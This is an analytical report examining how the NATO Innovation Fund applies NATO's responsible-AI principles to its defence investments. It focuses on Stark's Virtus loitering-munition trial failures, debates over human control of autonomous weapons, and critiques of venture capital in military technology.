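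Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*, for which reporters spoke to more than a dozen people, adds that Stark took four drones to Kenya and launched two. Accounts of a second battery fire differ. One of Resilience Media's sources said it happened in mid-air, while The Jerusalem Post reported that the drone ignited on impact. The difference matters because a battery that burns in flight endangers anyone below, including the drone's own side. The exercise took place in 35-degree heat and torrential rain, which may explain some of the trouble in Kenya but not the failures in Germany. Helsing's competing HX-2 drone reportedly hit on all 17 attempts in the German trial, so the task was possible with the technology of the time.

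Stark acknowledged that its drones crash. "We did not crash once or twice, we have crashed a hundred times," it replied, according to The Spectator Australia. Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* quotes a company statement that describes its method as "disciplined experimentation and rapid iteration". John Ridge, the fund's chief adoption officer, likewise told Resilience Media that "failures are a feature of innovation" and that the real test is whether a company learns from them and builds a better version.

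This is a reasonable defence of a prototype. The reliability principle requires testing, and a company whose drones never crash in tests is probably not testing hard enough. But the Virtus was more than a prototype. Stark's manager had told Calibre Defence in August that several Ukrainian units had been using it for many months, so soldiers were relying on it before it failed the trials. Ukraine may have had good reasons to accept that risk, but Ridge's test measures only improvement and sets no minimum reliability for weapons used in combat.

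Stark has done well by Ridge's test. All the participating makers scored direct hits in later German trials, according to an army statement reported by UNITED24 Media. CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) reports that the Virtus and HX-2 drones successfully completed a further German test campaign in November 2026. The following month, soldiers of a Danish reconnaissance regiment became the first in their country to finish training as Virtus operators, according to hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026). Latham had listed operator training among the points an investor should check.

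A hit on a test range is a poor guide to combat. The Jerusalem Post cites a Politico report that Helsing's drones, despite their success in the German trial, hit their targets in only five of 14 attempts in the Donbas. According to hartpunkt's *Näher an die Truppe* (2026), the German armed forces apparently expect the loitering munitions they have ordered to achieve an effective hit rate of at least 25% in battle. That is the only public numerical standard for these weapons, and it comes from a customer, not from the fund. It also measures only how often the drone hits the operator's intended target. A drone could meet it and still lock on to the wrong vehicle too often, because a test against a lone tank in a field does not show whether the software would avoid targeting a tractor.

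The fund has not disclosed whether the failures of October 2025 led to a new action plan for Stark or to further checks before it invested again. Its announcement of the second investment on 25 June 2026 covered electronic warfare research, production of thousands of systems a month and Stark's "flagship loitering munition programme", but did not mention the principles or responsible use (NATO Innovation Fund, 2026). In it, Patrick Schneider-Sikorsky, a partner who co-wrote the fund's 2025 paper arguing that military AI needs more than an ESG checklist, praised Stark's "exceptional ability to move from concept to deployment". Investment announcements are advertising, so the omission does not prove that nobody checked, although this was an obvious place to mention a check.

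### A weapons maker in a fund for commercial markets

Stark is a poor match for the kind of start-up the NATO Innovation Fund says it invests in. In its disclosure of June 2025, shortly before its first investment in Stark, the fund wrote that it invests in start-ups whose technologies are "primarily geared for commercial markets" and also have potential defence uses. It kept that wording in June 2026, the month of its second investment. Stark describes its business as equipping the armed forces of NATO members and partners such as Ukraine. Its Virtus weapon has no obvious civilian customer, although some of the parts might, such as the software for navigating without satellites.

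The investment still breaks no published exclusion, since the fund's list of banned weapons does not cover loitering munitions. The phrase about commercial markets is in the description of the fund's strategy, not among the exclusions, and it carries no minimum share or penalty. Under the policy, the fund also need only assess "if and how" a company's dual-use nature could help the alliance, which allows for a company with very little dual-use character. The more serious objection is that the disclosure has become inaccurate. The fund now says on its homepage, *Twenty-four NATO Allies. One mission*, that it evaluates every investment through the "lens" of defence, security and resilience. That describes the Stark deal better, and the fund could add it to the disclosure without selling any of its investments.

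### Robots, boats and chips

Other holdings fit the dual-use description better. ARX Robotics makes ground robots for military, commercial and humanitarian work, Tekever makes surveillance drones and Kraken makes uncrewed boats. According to the NATO Innovation Fund's *Accelerating Autonomy* (2025), all three have taken part in Task Force X, a NATO initiative that tests uncrewed systems with allied forces. Kraken's boats patrolled in the Baltic during the first round. In September 2025 ARX and Tekever joined German and Lithuanian troops in Lithuania for an exercise that combined reconnaissance, resupply and strike. The article's introduction also lists Stark as a participant, but Alex Kugajevsky, a principal on the fund's adoption team, names only ARX and Tekever in the interview.

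These trials give companies the feedback from soldiers that Latham wants, and a supply robot that breaks down does less harm than a munition that goes astray. But Stark differs less from the other companies than their product descriptions suggest. Kugajevsky says that autonomous systems "absolutely must" be modular, so that users can plug in a sensor or a weapon, and mentions tests of a loitering drone launched from a ground robot. Latham also wants design limits that keep a product to its intended use. A robot that can both carry ammunition and launch munitions has two use cases, and under the reliability principle its maker would have to test both. An assessment the fund made when the robot was a supply vehicle would no longer be enough.

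The problem is clearer with Fractile, one of the fund's first investments, which develops hardware to run large neural networks faster and with less energy. The same chip could run a hospital's language model or help an army choose targets, and Fractile might not know which. Latham's questions about training data and operators have no clear answer for such a company. The fund could ask who buys the chips and whether an attacker could tamper with them, but the chips do not have the single use case on which the reliability principle relies.

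### What fund staff have said about human control

Two members of the fund's staff have spoken publicly about how much control people should keep over weapons. Latham expressed a preference for "human judgment" over "meaningful human control" when StepStone asked about targeting that moves faster than people can follow. Ukrainian squads' use of the Virtus does involve human judgment, since a person selects each target.

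Kugajevsky was less definite when asked about the obstacles to adopting autonomous systems, and named the question of "how much human involvement should be retained, if any", as the technology advances and adversaries adapt. Kugajevsky expected important debate and decisions on this question. The words "if any" leave open the possibility of weapons without human involvement. Kugajevsky was commenting on the field, not stating policy, but the fund published the interview on its website. The interview later describes responsible use as fundamental to the fund's investment decisions.

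The two also differ on speed. Kugajevsky wants NATO to put "speed over perfection", while Latham told StepStone that the venture capital habit of moving fast and breaking things "absolutely does not work" in defence. The positions are compatible if a company moves fast on production and slowly on anything that can kill the wrong person, but that distinction is hard to maintain for a company that retrains its targeting software in hours.

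Stark, like Kugajevsky, has been open about the future. Phil Lockwood, its managing director and a former head of innovation at NATO, told the Financial Times in April 2025 that drones able to pick and hit targets without human approval were "not far off", according to DroneXL (2025). He added, "We're not comfortable at this stage reducing those controls." The NATO Innovation Fund offers companies support for up to 15 years, so it may still be a shareholder if Stark later reduces them.

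If Stark sold a Virtus that chose its own targets, no published exclusion would require the fund to give up its stake. The German government, however, told parliament that it rejects fully autonomous weapons beyond human control and wants them banned internationally, though it accepts autonomous functions under human control. The risk of losing the German army as a customer probably gives Stark a stronger reason to keep a person in charge than anything the fund has put in writing.

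## What outside observers have concluded

Researchers have written much about NATO's principles and about venture capital in the arms business, but very little about how the NATO Innovation Fund applies the principles to its investments. The two most relevant academic articles, one on NATO and one on American investors, do not cover the fund's Responsible Use Framework. Their criticism applies to the fund only where the fund shares the weakness they describe.

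### Whether anyone can enforce the principles

*NATO and Emerging Technologies* (Herzog and Kunertova, 2024) is the most thorough outside assessment of NATO's approach. It draws on NATO's strategy papers and interviews with seven senior officials in Brussels in March 2023. Herzog and Kunertova concluded that NATO has "neither the capacity nor mandate" to monitor how its members adopt technology or to make them comply with its standards. The success of the AI strategy therefore depends entirely on national authorities. If a defence ministry bought a reconnaissance drone without testing it properly, NATO could not block the purchase. They also found that NATO is short of technical experts and has moved some of them from other work to emerging technologies.

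NATO still has a reason to publish principles it cannot enforce. Many civilian engineers dislike military work, and in October 2022 a group of robot makers that included Boston Dynamics pledged not to weaponise their products. The pledge prompted NATO officials to think about the alliance's reputation among private companies. According to Herzog and Kunertova, NATO uses the principles to signal to such companies that it is ethical and trustworthy. The signal could lose its value if some members ignore the principles, because that would damage NATO's credibility. Herzog and Kunertova also see a possible military disadvantage, since Russia and China are unlikely to accept similar limits.

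The article mentions one incentive to comply, which is that governments and companies may hope for NATO's support for their innovations. The fund could strengthen that incentive because it has money to offer, but the article does not pursue the idea. It discusses the fund mainly as a source of money, and raises the concern that staff might judge technologies by civilian scientific measures and back products that armed forces cannot use.

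The interviews took place before the 2024 revision, and NATO officials know more about the alliance's intentions than about how each army uses its software. The article does not test any member's compliance. It also credits NATO with a certification for responsible AI that now backs the strategy, but NATO appears not to have published one.

A month after NATO adopted the principles, Kaushik (2021) wrote in *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that vague terms such as "appropriate levels" and "judgment and care" needed explaining, and that the strategy did not mention lethal autonomous weapons. Kaushik also asked whether a NATO member could count as a state that misuses AI, citing Turkey's use of AI-controlled drones in Libya. This criticism is based only on the public summary of the strategy, and the unpublished full text may contain definitions. NATO addressed part of the complaint in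 October 2022, when it extended the principles to autonomous systems, but it has not publicly explained the vague terms.

General wording has an advantage when technology changes quickly, because a detailed rule written for this year's vehicle detector might not fit next year's. An article in NATO's magazine *NATO Review* (NATO, 2020) recommended developing AI in short cycles, starting from a "flexible problem statement" instead of rigid requirements. *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance* (2024), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats the same pace of change as a danger. It argues that the red lines for an AI system become visible only once the system is in use, and that by then people are managing risks more than exercising responsibility.

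Short development cycles are also hard to combine with the well-defined use cases that the reliability principle requires. A team can have both only if it rewrites the use case whenever the product changes and then repeats the relevant tests. NATO has not said how large a change must be to require new tests.

### Whether Allies apply them alike

*Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), published two months before NATO adopted the principles, compared the positions of six US allies. France and Australia (which is not a NATO member) had the most developed views. Britain's and Canada's views were "emerging", and Germany's and the Netherlands' were "nascent". All six wanted to obey existing law, keep people central to decisions and look for ethical risks at the design stage. They differed mainly in how far they brought civilian ideas about trust and accountability into defence.

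Such differences could matter in a joint operation. If one army let its artillery fire at whatever a reconnaissance drone marked, while another required a second person to check each marking, the two could not simply share a list of targets. Stanley-Lockman warned that allies might field systems under different legal authorisations and rules of engagement, and that a country with stricter standards might seem unwilling to take its share of the risk.

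The ranking reflects how much each government had published by 2021, as Stanley-Lockman acknowledges, so a ministry with strict internal rules could still rank at the bottom. The study also leaves out autonomous weapons. Britain has since published more, including the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which describes an ethics panel, set up in 2021, that advises on the ministry's AI policies and challenges them. This is the ministry's own account, and the panel's existence does not show that its advice has changed any weapon.

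The German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026) still saw a need for "at least a baseline standard on AI for specific military use cases", five years after NATO called its principles a baseline. It warns that without such a standard, allies will struggle to field systems that work together, and conflicting standards could split the market. The drone maker might then have to prepare different test records for each ministry. The NATO Innovation Fund could reduce this work by asking all its drone companies for the same records, though no ministry would have to accept them.

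### The case against venture capital

The political theorist Elke Schwarz has made the fullest argument that venture capital is a bad influence on military ethics. *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (Schwarz, 2025) begins with how venture funds make money. Most start-ups fail or stay small, and about 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns. Suppose a fund puts equal sums into 100 companies and wants three times its money back, the low end of what most funds aim for. At that ratio, six of the companies must return about 30 times the original investment on average, while the other 94 together return little more than the fund put into them.

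Few defence companies grow as fast as their investors want. *Unicorns for Uniforms* (Schwarz, 2024) cites an investor's estimate that the sale of a software start-up can bring a multiple of ten or fifteen, while the sale of a defence start-up usually brings one or two. Investors therefore want companies that can grow large enough for the stock market, preferably within about ten years. The start-up also has to raise money every 12 to 18 months, each time at a higher valuation, but the Pentagon has often needed 18 to 24 months to finalise a contract. Schwarz writes that the demand for growth "disincentivises prudence". A founder under this pressure has a reason to promise too much and to resent a year of tests.

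Investors also lobby governments to buy faster, hiring former officials to help, and some of their companies have sued over contracts. Schwarz points to Pentagon agreements that bypass the usual procurement rules with less oversight, and to a 2022 Pentagon guide that recommends a "fail fast, fail cheap" approach to prototypes. The fund's chief adoption officer defended Stark's failures in similar terms. That approach is harder to defend at the front than on a closed test range, where it does little harm and a crash may be the cheapest way to find a fault. In *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, Schwarz (2026) describes how start-ups "battle test" weapons in Ukraine, which raises their valuations and gives investors a reason to want a weapon in combat early.

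Schwarz relies on speeches, company statements, lobbying and changes in US procurement. These are good evidence that investors want faster purchasing and that the Pentagon has moved toward it. They do not show that venture-backed weapons are less well tested than those of established companies, because that would require comparing test records, which armies rarely publish. Test results also differ among start-ups. Venture investors back both Stark, whose drones missed their targets in the German trial of October 2025, and Helsing, whose drones reportedly hit theirs.

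Ethical commitments may also weaken for reasons other than venture capital. *When algorithms go to war*, a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the British group Privacy International, examines the military contracts of 17 large companies and finds that companies' own ethical commitments have eroded. It describes only two, Anduril and Palantir, as venture-backed. The others include Microsoft, Nvidia and Lockheed Martin, which no longer depend on venture investors. The report deliberately focuses on the largest companies, so it provides little evidence about very small start-ups.

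Other critics add less evidence than one might expect from their number. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, draws on Schwarz in *Venture Capital and the Militarization of Innovation* to warn that start-up culture fits badly with military reliability and accountability. The ICRC post also discusses venture investors' financial interests as an obstacle to governing military AI.

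### How far the argument applies to the fund

The NATO Innovation Fund differs from a typical venture fund because governments own it and it plans for its investments to mature in about 15 years. Its *Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026) calls it a "patient capital vehicle". The fund accepts part of Schwarz's diagnosis. In an article about NATO countries with smaller defence markets, the NATO Innovation Fund (2026) wrote that traditional venture capital is "poorly aligned with defence innovation cycles", because defence technologies take a long time to develop, need extensive testing and earn money late.

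But one patient shareholder cannot set a company's pace alone. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's firm, co-led the round in which the NATO Innovation Fund invested in Stark for the second time. Schwarz names Founders Fund among the American firms most responsible for making conflict seem normal, but grants that European investors do not all behave the same way. Stark's investors might disagree if the company had to choose between longer testing and faster production, and the NATO Innovation Fund has not said publicly what it would do.

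The fund also demands speed. In the same 2025 paper that calls for responsible use to be "at the core", Murray and colleagues ask governments to reserve part of their procurement budgets for cycles of one to two years instead of ten. They want industry to work towards monthly or even weekly upgrades. Ukraine's experience supports them, since a drone that cannot adapt to new jamming soon becomes useless. A company can rerun recorded footage through a vehicle detector every week, but it cannot repeat field trials in snow, rain and summer heat that often. Murray and colleagues do not say which tests a company may skip when an upgrade is urgent.

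### The fund's reply

Brooke Latham, the fund's head of sustainability, told StepStone that responsible design is a "core strategic advantage" for a company because soldiers want products they can control and trust. Latham also said that a serious failure could ruin the business. This argument is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as a drone missing or ignoring an order to return. But if the software mistakes a farmer's tractor for a tank, the person harmed most is the farmer, who is not a customer. Commercial pressure so supports reliability and governability better than it supports bias mitigation. Latham gave no example of a company winning a contract through responsible design.

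The fund also argues that investors who exclude defence give up their influence over it. Murray and colleagues object to blanket exclusions that put arms companies alongside tobacco and gambling, although they accept that "certain limitations are necessary". Latham told StepStone that a pension fund's exclusions also bind the venture funds it invests in, and that some start-ups with defence contracts cannot open a bank account. Suzanne Tavill, StepStone's head of responsible investment, added that many institutions with such exclusions already own shares in companies like Microsoft, whose services Ukraine uses in the war. The NATO Innovation Fund (2025) later repeated the call for shorter exclusion lists and suggested that banks consider faster due diligence for suppliers that a defence ministry has approved.

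This is a good argument against excluding the whole industry, but a weaker one against excluding particular weapons. An investor can help a drone maker improve its tests and still announce that it will sell its stake if the company builds a weapon that chooses its own targets. A clear limit like this might even increase the investor's influence, because the founder would know in advance that crossing it would lead the investor to sell.

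The fund's influence also depends on how badly a company needs its money. ImpactAlpha's *Why more responsible investors are needed in defense VC investing* reports that venture investment in European defence has reached four times its 2019 level, and cites an estimate that the number of European venture firms investing in the field tripled within a year. If the new investors have no interest in responsible use, the case for having some who care about it is stronger. But the growth also gives a founder who dislikes the fund's action plan more investors to choose from.

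PAX treats excluding companies from investment as a way to influence them. Its report *Invested in War* (2026) found that Europe's five largest pension funds, and three of its five largest insurers, still invested in arms producers that supply states where the weapons may well be used against civilians. PAX hopes that stricter investment policies will push those producers to stop such sales. The report's data date from April 2025 and cover large arms companies, so they do not show what works with start-ups. The NATO Innovation Fund could strengthen its case by describing a product that a company redesigned on the fund's advice, but it appears not to have published such an example.

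### Criticism of the fund itself

The most direct criticism of the fund is Responsible Statecraft's *NATO takes the plunge into the world of venture capital*, an opinion article written soon after the fund announced its first investments in 2024. It argues that the fund's operations "appear opaque" and cites a TechCrunch journalist's point that nobody can tell whether there are companies the fund would refuse to support. It also predicts that the fund's start-ups will lobby for contracts and influence, as American start-ups have.

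The article offers little evidence. It infers opacity mainly from the fund's statement that NATO has no money in it and no part in its decisions, but a fund can be independent and still publish a great deal. The article quotes a researcher who fears "unwarranted influence" by the arms industry, but the researcher is talking about NATO's funding arrangements in general. The article does not examine the fund's policies or any of its investment decisions.

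Even so, Responsible Statecraft's complaint about missing limits was fair at the time, because the fund had not yet excluded banned weapons. The complaint about opacity is more valid today, since the yearly reviews of responsible use apparently remain unpublished.

Press attention to the fund has mainly concerned matters other than ethics. Sifted's *NATO Innovation Fund chair Fiona Murray* (2025) notes that the fund has faced "significant scrutiny" since 2023, and first discusses its original founding team.

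National parliaments could find out more than journalists, because the governments that own the fund can ask it for the reviews. The German government's answers to parliament in 2026 covered AI regulation and responsibility for autonomous weapons, not how the fund chooses and supervises companies. A member of parliament in any country that co-owns the fund could ask how many companies the fund reviewed last year, and how many had to change a product or repeat a test. A minister might refuse on commercial grounds to name the companies, but could still give the totals.
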